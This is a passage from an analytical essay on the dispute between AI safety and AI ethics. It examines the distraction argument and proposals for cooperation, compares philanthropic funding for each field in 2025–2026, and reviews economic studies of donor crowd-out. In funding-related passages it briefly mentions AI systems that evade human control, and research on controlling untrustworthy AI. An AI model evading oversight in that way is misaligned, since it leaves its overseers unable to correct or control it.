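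If this is right, money spent on present harms buys most of the protection that x-risk donors want, and dedicated x-risk funding is unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues answer that separate teams of researchers could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If that also counts as a human failing, then every technological disaster comes from human failings and the first premise is uninformative. They add that finding out which failings matter most may require research on doomsday scenarios. Their answer is a good defense of some dedicated x-risk funding, but it doesn't establish how much.

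### A contest for standing

If the two worries help each other, as the police example suggests, it is odd that people call one a distraction from the other. Nobody says that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption. One explanation from the x-risk side is that the complaint is really about status. The people who campaign against incompetent policing mostly campaign against corrupt policing too, so public attention to them helps both causes. In the United States, by contrast, the people who want to send troops against drug cartels and the people who want more methadone clinics are usually opponents. Calling the cartels a distraction sounds normal in that debate because a victory for one group makes its whole outlook more respectable at the other's expense.

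AI is more like the drug example. If a government acts on extinction risk, it implies that the people who warned about it for years were right and that those who mocked them were wrong. Gebru's side would then lose credibility on bias too, even though nobody had refuted its claims about bias.

One objection is that critics may call extinction risk a distraction because they think the danger is unreal, and that status has little to do with it. Suppose newspapers filled up with reports that demons were possessing police officers. A campaigner against corruption could reasonably call this a distraction, whatever she felt about the people who believed in demons. The reply is that if she saw the believers as allies, she would be gentler, and might praise them for noticing that something was wrong with the police. Disbelief alone would then not explain the critics' hostility.

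The status account is hard to test because it is about other people's hidden motives, and it applies equally well to safety researchers who sneer at ethics. It also describes one way displacement could happen, which helps the critics' case more than its supporters may notice. If trustees and lawmakers have room for only a few trusted advisers on AI, then standing is scarce even when money isn't, and a field that loses standing may later lose grants.

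### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues give the most careful reply to the critics. They first challenge the Distraction Argument's premise that talk of extinction has four effects. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does x-risk talk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
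|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | They find no evidence | Not necessarily, since investment could support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debate and push for self-regulation | Partly; they are prominent but not alone | Probably not; their power came first | It could, but companies lobby this way in every industry |
| Companies steer discussion toward future risks | Little sign of a consistent pattern | Companies seem to prefer other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
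| Politicians write laws for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

On the second effect, they observe that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products. If AI executives exaggerate theirs, that is unusual, and it would be a risky way to avoid regulation because frightened voters tend to want more of it.

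The evidence on the third effect is thin. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 while Google took the feature offline, but this shows a company reacting to a public embarrassment. They also cite whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. They infer that the company would rather suppress discussion of every harm than exploit talk of extinction, but a company could do both by keeping its staff quiet while its chief executive talks about the distant future.

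Their example of the fourth effect is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. The example does show a politician acting on present harms, but lawmakers had already spent time passing the bill he vetoed.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, that such effects distract from present harms, by arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They cite a 2023 compilation of search trends and continuing grants to ethics organizations as suggestive evidence. They also admit that the four effects could cause some distraction, if not a significant amount. Someone worried about today's models might pay to remove bias and toxic language from training data, which someone worried about extinction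 might consider useless.

They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", which is fair for the versions of the argument made in newspapers. It is a weaker defense of x-risk donors, because the premises don't mention their grants. A lack of evidence that talk of extinction caused distraction is also weak support for the claim that it didn't, particularly when hardly anyone has looked.

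### Would agreement about the odds end the quarrel?

The argument about distraction may stand in for a disagreement about how likely and how bad each danger is. Critics object to the focus on extinction because they think the risk is unreal or unknowable, not because it lies in the future. Safety researchers care about extinction because everyone would die, and they would care just as much if it were due next week. On this view, the two sides would have nothing left to argue about if they agreed on the likelihood and severity of each danger.

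This thesis works well at the extremes. If people believed there was a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying within a few decades, hardly any critic would call the risk a distraction. If everyone put the chance at one in a trillion, most x-risk donors would stop funding the work. The thesis also fits much of the critics' writing. Richards and colleagues, for example, base a good part of their case on the claim that rogue AI is very unlikely to cause extinction.

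Between those extremes, agreeing on the risk settles less. Two donors who both put the risk at one in ten thousand will still calculate very different expected losses if only one of them counts people who might live in the future.

Loi and colleagues reject the calculation. They point out that probabilities of superintelligence come from polling experts about something that has never happened, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin flip by repeated trials. They also hold that some duties can't be summed across people. If a government violates a person's dignity, a benefit to someone else does not cancel the violation, so it is wrong to multiply by future generations. They would therefore still disagree with a donor who multiplies, even if both accepted the same odds.

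They also suggest that human rights violations might erode democracy, and that an eroded democracy might fail to coordinate against any existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they say it needs empirical research. A donor who believed them could accept a high estimate of existential risk and spend the money on courts and a free press.

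The two sides also disagree about who should have power over AI. If Gebru and an x-risk donor both came to believe in a one-in-ten chance of extinction, the donor might pay researchers inside AI companies to make their systems controllable. Gebru might instead pay people to stop those companies from building them, and object that the companies shouldn't be in charge of the remedy. Roytburg and Miller similarly write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also calls it simplistic to blame the divide on money and competition alone, and describes debates that keep returning to different values and ideas of evidence.

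Agreement about the size of the risks would probably end much of the argument about whether x-risk money is misallocated, but it would not settle who should decide how to spend it. Reaching agreement would require better estimates from both fields. Safety researchers argue constantly about the probability of doom, but people on their side complain that ethics researchers seldom estimate the total scale of the harms they document.

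### Proposals to work together

People wanted to join the two efforts before the quarrel over the open letters began. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that seeing the two sets of issues as disconnected was a mistake.

Sætra and Danaher propose using a risk matrix, a grid that most large companies already use to place each danger by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In their tentative version, runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely and has a smaller overall impact. They argue that effort should be proportionate to each risk and that the responses should fit together. They compare this to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive climate policy, and where competent managers would prepare for both.

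The most useful part of this proposal is the list of responses. A manager can treat a risk, transfer it to someone else (with insurance, for example), end the activity that causes it, or tolerate it. A critic could therefore put extinction on the matrix and argue for tolerating it, without calling it science fiction. But ranking dangers doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve against each. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to use the matrix, because they regard the choice of which risks to measure as political from the start. For these critics, Sætra and Danaher suggest a truce in areas of overlapping concern, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

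Brauner and Chan trace present and future AI harms to the same two problems: nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its designers intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before they have checked them. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. It had replaced human judgment with software to be more efficient, and Brauner and Chan fear that the same pressure will one day lead people to hand more important decisions to more capable systems.

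They recommend four measures. Governments would oversee the supply of computing power and data, and could monitor who uses a great deal of computing power and for what. Independent auditors would examine AI laboratories for bias, as they already do, and in future for systems that evade human control. People would have real oversight of critical decisions, and nobody would build lethal autonomous weapons. Companies would spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and transparent and on studying its effects on society, and researchers outside industry would receive much more public money. This last measure would shift funding from AI development to both fields, instead of from one field to the other.

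Some of this joint work already exists. In November 2023, researchers from both fields met at Stanford for two days to discuss what safety research should promise, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). "Sociotechnical" here means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

Papers that try to join AI safety and AI ethics are still rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the papers in their sample on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without really engaging with it, 59 tried to build common ground, and 32 attacked it. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, and safety papers were more likely to take the other two approaches. Automated scoring is imprecise, but the disengaged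 majority is too large for scoring errors to explain.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend connecting the two fields' research problems without merging their communities, at least for now. The communities have different priorities and funders, and they think separate lines of inquiry may be worth keeping. Roytburg and Miller also want shared research programs and venues. They found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and that removing the 300 best-connected authors from the network raises the share of within-field collaborations from 83% to about 90%. A donor who wanted the fields to cooperate could therefore do a lot by supporting a few hundred people.

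### The critics' answer

Critics reply that the better-funded field will shape anything the two build together. Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and they accept that accountability work and safety research could in theory inform each other. In their view, this "breaks down" once one side treats extinction as categorically more important and the people who control that story also control large resources. Under those conditions, a joint program would fund work on present harms only after the side focused on extinction was satisfied with the work on extinction.

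Monitoring very large training runs would help governments find the systems that safety researchers fear most. But it would probably have missed the Dutch fraud profiles, because software that sorts families by risk doesn't need an enormous data center. A joint law built around large models would therefore mostly serve the AI safety field. Audits have the same problem to a lesser degree, because an auditor with a month can't test for everything, and someone has to choose what to test for.

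In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that policy must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) acknowledged that her mention of current harms drew applause but argued that the speech still centered policymaking on "safe AI". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that each field may cite the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities.

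Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", rejects the premise that there is a rift to repair. In a 2023 essay that OODA Loop excerpted, she called it ahistorical to describe the two groups as a "schism". She has also said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies", since in her view they arrived late and ignored earlier critics.

Little of this rules out cooperation if the less-funded side helps set the terms. AlgorithmWatch says it is open to borrowing forecasting and other quantitative methods, as long as they don't obscure questions of justice and autonomy. It already develops tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which compare risks systematically, state the limits of such comparisons and include a range of outside views. A safety funder who wanted to test the critics' suspicion could pay for one of these assessments and let AlgorithmWatch choose which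 risks to assess.

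## How much money each side receives, and from whom

The suspicion that AI safety would dominate any joint effort depends on how much more money it has. Manifund's figures imply that donors will give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations and the closest counterpart on the present-harms side, has pledged an average of $100 million a year. Both totals include some grants that arguably belong elsewhere and omit other money. Depending on how someone classifies the grants, AI safety can receive less than twice as much as work on present harms or nearly sixty times as much.

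### Who gives to AI safety

Manifund compiles its bulletin from public databases, job postings and private communications, and guesses when those sources lack a figure. The November 2026 edition gives figures for thirteen funders. A dash in the table below means the bulletin has no figure for that year.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Technical safety research, AI policy, training and new organizations |
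| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Gifts from wealthy donors it advises, plus its own AI fund |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced systems |
| Astralis Foundation | — | $100M | AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly existential risk from AI |
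| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Pooled grant rounds with part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research on AI safety |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Small grants to newcomers and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | $10M | Individuals and young organizations |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projects that apply in public |
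| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Early-stage research and governance |
| **Total** | **about $566M** | **about $1.85B** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its main donor, Moskovitz, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, and Tallinn is providing the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026. So the critics are right that a few very rich people decide where most of this money goes. Astralis is an exception, with more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving has also been looking for other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and over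 $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

Figures for Coefficient Giving's AI funding in 2025 differ. Manifund's total of $409 million combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. That is more than the total of the AI fund's public list for the year, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish every grant.

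Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics. But Coefficient Giving itself expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building, and it counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. If that's right, the whole $1 billion is for AI, and the more important uncertainty is when the recipients will spend it.

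Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. A commitment counts in full in the year Coefficient Giving makes it, even if the recipient needs until 2029 to spend the money. The public database lags behind these commitments. By mid-October it showed only about $287 million for 2026, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit that year.

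Forecasts of this funding have also changed a lot. In his March 2026 letter, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to nearly triple. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin estimated Longview's 2026 giving by doubling the rise in its published total from January to June, which comes to about $354 million. The November edition lists $200 million, based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's extrapolation from a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

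Some of the other rows also include money for causes besides AI. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, through a charity called Less Death.

Double counting makes only a small difference to the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants to people moving into AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund passes some of its money through Manifund. Removing BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund would lower the total by $108 million, or about 6%.

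The table also leaves out most company and government funding. In October 2026, for example, Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Including such sums would widen the gap, but a complaint about philanthropy doesn't cover them.

### Who gives to work on present harms

The foundations in Humanity AI will meet their $500 million pledge partly from their own budgets and partly through a pooled fund. The MacArthur Foundation says the coalition will "drive new investments", but a foundation that already made grants on AI and democracy could presumably count its next such grant toward the pledge, so it is unclear how much of the $500 million will be extra money.

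The pooled fund gives a better idea of what the coalition wants to support. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for its first twelve recipients and sets aside $10 million for an open call. Sorted by how directly they deal with the damage AI already does, the first $8 million looks like this:

| Kind of work | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
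| Accountability, rights and repair | AI Now Institute, DAIR, Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, TechEquity | $2.5M |
| Public participation, journalism and guidance | AI Civics, Pulitzer Center, Partnership on AI, Student Defense | $4.5M |
| Foreign policy and the arts | Council on Foreign Relations, Kinfolk Tech | $1M |

Every recipient gets $500,000 except AI Civics, a $3 million project led by Data & Society that will host discussions in libraries around the US about how communities can have a say over AI. AI Now's grant pays for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government, and DAIR's is for connecting researchers who work with their own communities. Critics of x-risk funding would readily count both grants as money for their side. They would find it harder to count the grants to Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology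 to change how people remember the past, and the Council on Foreign Relations, which will analyze policy on AI issues facing the US and the world.

By the strictest definition, 31% of the money goes to work on present harms. If public participation, journalism and guidance also count, the share is 88%. The Algorithmic Justice League, whose founder makes the diversion claim most directly, is not among the first recipients.

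The names of the coalition's five areas don't show which side the money goes to, either. The MacArthur Foundation's description of "security" includes automated decisions about credit and lending, where discrimination is a familiar problem, though the name suggests a concern with weapons. MacArthur's new program on AI Opportunity, which is about who gets to create, use and benefit from the technology, is as hard to assign to one side as the coalition's money for schools.

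The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years to help create AI tools for people such as public defenders, parole officers and social workers, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). This comes to about $67 million a year and is meant to help Americans in precarious situations. But AI ethics researchers audit software like the tools for parole officers for bias, so some critics would sooner count this money as a source of present harm than as a remedy for it.

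Humanity AI's $100 million a year also excludes funders outside the coalition, such as Open Society Foundations and the European AI & Society Fund, so it understates the field's total funding. However, it overstates what the coalition's own members will spend on harms in the narrow sense.

Individual grants differ more clearly in size. Resolution's $160 million is twenty times Humanity AI's first round of pooled grants and nearly a third of Humanity AI's five-year pledge. DAIR's $500,000 would be a small grant at Coefficient Giving, although it has made much smaller ones.

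### Grants that fit either total

Two journalism grants are counted on different sides solely because of who funded them. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists report on AI, which is counted in the present-harm total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025, which is counted in the safety total. A reporter supported by either center could write about wrongful arrests or about AI systems escaping human control.

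Work on misuse is also hard to assign to one side. Macroscopic wants to prevent misuse, and the OpenAI Foundation funds defenses against cyberattacks. Criminals already use AI for fraud, so misuse is a present harm, but safety funders also worry about far more capable attacks in the future. The same improvement in a bank's defenses may help with both, and there is no principled way to divide its cost between them.

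Some donors deliberately support both fields. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it as a backer of the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropists in late 2023. Tallinn also contributed to the fund. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched with €50 million in September 2026, covers loss of control over AI as well as concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on how people develop and treat each other.

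The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, isn't in Manifund's main table. Its eight grants for 2025 totaled $7.08 million. Its program for people who make online content about AI now prioritizes the industry's "race-to-replace" and escalating harms from advanced systems, alongside loss of control. The program could therefore support videos about workers losing their jobs to AI, which the institute's critics might also make.

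### What the Fairness Track pays for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most explicit arrangement for funding both sides. In 2024 it added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track to its main grant round. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one in which "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances". The fund fears that AI may let people with advantages entrench them and push its burdens onto people who are already worse off. It set up separate tracks because it thinks people associate fairness with the political left and freedom with the right, so evaluators looking for consensus could neglect both.

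*URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes the Fairness Track as part of the fund's main panel of evaluators and lists its goals as resisting monopolies in AI development, empowering the global majority and making AI governance more inclusive. These are AI ethics goals, and Whittaker would probably not object to the first.

The fund calls fairness a moral imperative in its own right, but also "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity". Critics would like the second reason less, and it fits AlgorithmWatch's suspicion that present harms come second in joint programs. Since the fund claims both motives, the work it has paid for is better evidence of its priorities than its statements are.

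In each round, evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant organization. The funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and an algorithm combines these judgments into recommended grants. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, so the Fairness evaluators' influence depended on the weight he gave them. The three Fairness evaluators were Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who wrote the study of the divide between the fields, and Irene Solaiman, who works on AI policy.

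They recommended $1.8 million of the round's $34.3 million, slightly less than the $2–4 million the fund had expected. The fund had expected the same range from the Freedom evaluators, who recommended $14 million.

Their largest recommendations were $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, and $170,000 each for FAR AI and a responsible-AI lab at Cornell University. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative got $154,000, and a collaboration between the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a center at the University of California got $141,000. Smaller sums went to groups working on technical standards, on AI and human values, and on access to AI. DAIR, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League don't appear in the fund's published list for any track.

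Critics would probably recognize the Cornell lab and the AI & Democracy Foundation, which together received a fifth of the track's money, as doing their kind of work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI and the Berkeley collaboration, which received about a third, look much more like AI safety. The rest could be counted on either side. The Center for Humane Technology, best known for its warnings about social media, received $468,000 in the same round, none of it from the Fairness evaluators.

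Applicants could flag their applications for either track or both, and the evaluators often recommended money across tracks. Organizations that flagged only fairness received $3.6 million, and those that flagged both fairness and freedom received $10.7 million. The fund's fairness money for 2025 was thus $1.8 million if counted by who chose the grants, $3.6 million if counted by applicants that flagged only fairness, or $14.3 million if applicants that flagged both are included.

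The Fairness Track grew to $8.02 million in 2026, about 13% of the recommended total, according to Manifund. The Freedom Track received $31.2 million. If the 2026 evaluators chose the same mix of work as their predecessors, about $1.6 million of the Fairness money would go to work that critics would consider part of their own field.

The fund's other choices don't suggest that critics have much say. During the 2026 round it started consulting nine outside organizations about disputed grants, without giving them a vote. The four it has named are the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, the research center CHAI and the Foundation for American Innovation, none of which is an AI ethics organization. The organization that runs the fund also says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. That caution is understandable after a round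 that drew a backlash from some of its own evaluators. But it's unclear whether the rule would exclude a scholar who accuses AI safety's donors of eugenics.

### The OpenAI Foundation's other programs

The OpenAI Foundation's total is even harder to sort. Its three priority programs are life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The foundation considers the economic effects of AI part of its resilience agenda but is developing that work as a separate program because of its scale. Manifund counts only AI resilience toward the $250 million. The safety total therefore omits any grants for civil society or for workers whose jobs AI changes, and so does Humanity AI's total.

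Manifund cites a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report that the foundation had announced seven commitments totaling $815 million across all its programs. It had approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. It is unclear how much of this will reach work on present harms. As of 1 November the foundation had not published the list of AI resilience grants it was finalizing in June, so outsiders can't check how much goes to young people and how much to biological threats.

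Critics ought to count much of the economic program as funding for their side, since labor is one of Humanity AI's five areas and AI Now's grant from the coalition covers it too. Many wouldn't, because of where the money comes from. The foundation's money depends on its stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the AI resilience team. Someone who thinks the main problem is the power of a few AI companies would see a grant from OpenAI's part-owner to study displaced workers as an extension of that power, even if it paid for excellent research.

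When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest. An investment in AI safety can therefore become an asset of a malaria charity, which makes it hard to classify by cause. The OpenAI Foundation can't easily adopt this arrangement while its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares.

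### How the ratio changes

The table below compares funding for the two fields under different counting rules. The Humanity AI figure is always a fifth of the five-year pledge, which assumes the foundations spend it evenly.

| AI safety money | Present-harm money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All expected 2026 giving, $1.85B | The 31% of Humanity AI's yearly amount that matches the strictest reading of its first grants, $31M | 59 to 1 |
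| All expected 2026 giving, $1.85B | Humanity AI, $100M | 19 to 1 |
| The same, with Coefficient Giving's $1B spread over three years, $1.19B | Humanity AI, $100M | 12 to 1 |
| All expected 2026 giving, less a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's, $1.79B | Humanity AI plus that quarter, $163M | 11 to 1 |
| All 2025 giving, $566M | Humanity AI, $100M | 5.7 to 1 |
| All 2025 giving, $566M | Humanity AI plus the Gates and Ballmer pledge, $167M | 3.4 to 1 |
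| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025, $157M | Humanity AI, $100M | 1.6 to 1 |

Most of these rules are defensible. Spreading large commitments over three years accounts for recipients spending them slowly, but Humanity AI's five-year pledge should then be treated the same way. Moving a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's money to present harms assumes that the foundation splits its resilience budget evenly among four subjects and that only its work on young people concerns present harms. That's a guess, but it shows how much one funder can affect the ratio, which falls from 19 to 11 when about $60 million is moved.

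The last row is the hardest to defend because it leaves out policy and field-building on the safety side but keeps schools and the arts on the present-harms side. Quoting it to defend x-risk philanthropy would be slightly misleading. Quoting the first row to criticize x-risk philanthropy would be too, because that row applies a strict definition to Humanity AI and none to the safety funders.

No reasonable amount of reclassification would close the 2026 gap. Funding for present harms would have to rise by $1.75 billion a year to match the safety total. The Ford Foundation has a $16 billion endowment, and US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which for Ford is about $800 million across all its causes. Spending all of that on AI's present harms would cover less than half the difference. The 2025 gap of $466 million is less certain, because uncounted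 grants from Open Society Foundations and others could have closed some of it, but closing all of it would have taken nearly five more coalitions the size of Humanity AI.

The funding is imbalanced, as claimed, and the imbalance is growing. If the ten foundations had given $100 million in each year, the share of combined funding going to present harms would have fallen from 15% in 2025 to 5% in 2026, entirely because safety funding grew.

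That growth may continue. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donors, which will probably include Anthropic shareholders who have pledged part of their wealth. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. That figure includes investments as well as grants, and the post may overstate the sums because it is meant to attract applicants. It also estimates that one newly hired grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, which is more than Humanity AI's first pooled grants and its open call combined.

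## Whether the money would otherwise have gone to present harms

Going by Manifund's figures, donors will give about $1.3 billion more to AI safety in 2026 than they gave in 2025. That growth reduces funding for present-harm work only if the same donors would otherwise have funded that work, or if their gifts lead other donors to give less to it. Totals alone don't show whether either is true. Economists, mostly studying households, have examined the more general question of whether people who give more to one cause give less to others.

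### What economists have measured

People who feel rich or generous give more to every cause, which makes it hard to tell whether giving to one reduces giving to others. To find out, an economist needs an event that raises giving to one cause and would not otherwise affect giving to the rest. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) uses tornadoes, which strike without warning and damage only a narrow strip of land.

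"Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed? Evidence from Deadly Tornadoes" uses US tax records by ZIP code for 2002 to 2017 and the paths of the 327 tornadoes that killed someone in those years. It looks at households in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, who would hear about the disaster but weren't hit by it. For each death, these households together gave about $2.21 million more to all causes combined. If people set aside a fixed sum for charity and only decide how to divide it, that total shouldn't have risen. The estimate has a standard error of $1.09 million, so the true figure could be close to zero or above $4 million.

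Deryugina and Marx also checked charities' tax filings. Charities near the tornado received about $740,000 more per death. Charities in the places where the extra donors lived showed no loss, though this test couldn't detect cuts in those donors' gifts to charities in other states. An earlier version of the paper reported that the data ruled out substitution rates above 16%, or about 16 cents lost by other charities for each new dollar. This is evidence against large effects, but a rate of 5% would easily fit the same data.

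*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) studied major fundraising appeals in Britain. The 2017 working version used daily records of 107,559 people with dedicated donation accounts. It covered six national appeals between 2009 and 2014 by the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella group of 13 aid charities. For five weeks after an appeal began, gifts to the committee and its members ran at nearly five times their normal level. Gifts to all other charities also rose, by 10%, and then fell below normal. Over 20 weeks, gifts to other charities were about normal overall, and total giving was almost 7% higher.

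So the appeals mostly brought in new money, and they changed when donors gave to other charities. But health charities received 5% less over the 20 weeks, so a flat average across other charities can hide losses for some of them. The average may also have fallen slightly. Scharf and colleagues calculated that other charities would have lost 4.5% if the appeals had only moved money around, and their central estimate was a loss of 0.8%. That implies a crowd-out rate of about 0.18, although it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

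They also built a model of why people give, based on "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving. The pattern they observed fits the model only if the glow from one charity can replace the glow from another. The appeals raised total giving enough to hide this substitution. Rising gifts to both AI safety and AI ethics therefore don't show that donors see the two as complementary, because donors who treat them as substitutes could still give more to each if total giving grew fast enough.

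Other research has found much larger losses. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2020), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, compared donations to the American Red Cross with donations to US political candidates. In the six weeks after a large foreign disaster, Red Cross donations rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%, or 42 cents less for politics per extra dollar for relief. To test the reverse effect, they compared neighboring counties on either side of a television market's border, which see different amounts of campaign advertising. Red Cross donations fell by 33 cents for each extra political dollar.

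These results don't contradict the tornado study. Political donations aren't tax-deductible in the United States, so Deryugina and Marx couldn't have seen a loss there. Together the studies suggest that the rate depends heavily on which two causes are competing, but none of them covers AI. The rate between AI ethics and AI safety should arguably be high, since both offer donors a way to make AI less dangerous, while tornado relief and a local museum offer them quite different things.

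### From households to foundations

A household can give to a new cause by eating out less. But a foundation usually works from a budget that its trustees approve, so when one program gets more, another is likely to get less. So displacement could well be stronger within a single foundation than in the household studies.

But most x-risk money and most present-harm money come from different foundations, and Ford's budget doesn't shrink when Moskovitz funds a laboratory. His grants would reduce Ford's only if someone at Ford changed their mind, perhaps because AI now seemed to have plenty of funders. The household studies provide little evidence on whether this happens, because they track what donors do with their own money.

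Foundations seem to change their priorities slowly. Candid's *Few large U.S. foundations changed giving priorities after 2016 presidential election* reports that only 12% of the large foundations it surveyed made notable changes, most often to help immigrants. After the attacks of September 2001, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, most grantmakers kept their focus, and many explained that the groups they already supported were hurting. If the attacks did not change most foundations' priorities, growth in other funders' AI grants probably won't either. Any displacement that did happen would also be slow to appear.

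The other question is what the x-risk donors would otherwise have funded, and Tuna and Moskovitz matter most here. A profile of Tuna in Forbes India reports that the largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium. When she began, she interviewed hundreds of experts and ignored the many who told her to fund causes she was passionate about. In global health, each dollar granted must now do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000. It would be hard for an audit of hiring software to meet that standard.

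The couple also want to give away most of their fortune as fast as they can, but the fortune keeps growing, which makes this hard. For donors in that position, a grant to AI safety needn't displace anything, because they run short of good grants before they run short of money. Their recent giving fits this, since even the cause most likely to lose funding has gained. In July 2026, while its AI commitments were on course to nearly triple, Coefficient Giving also raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

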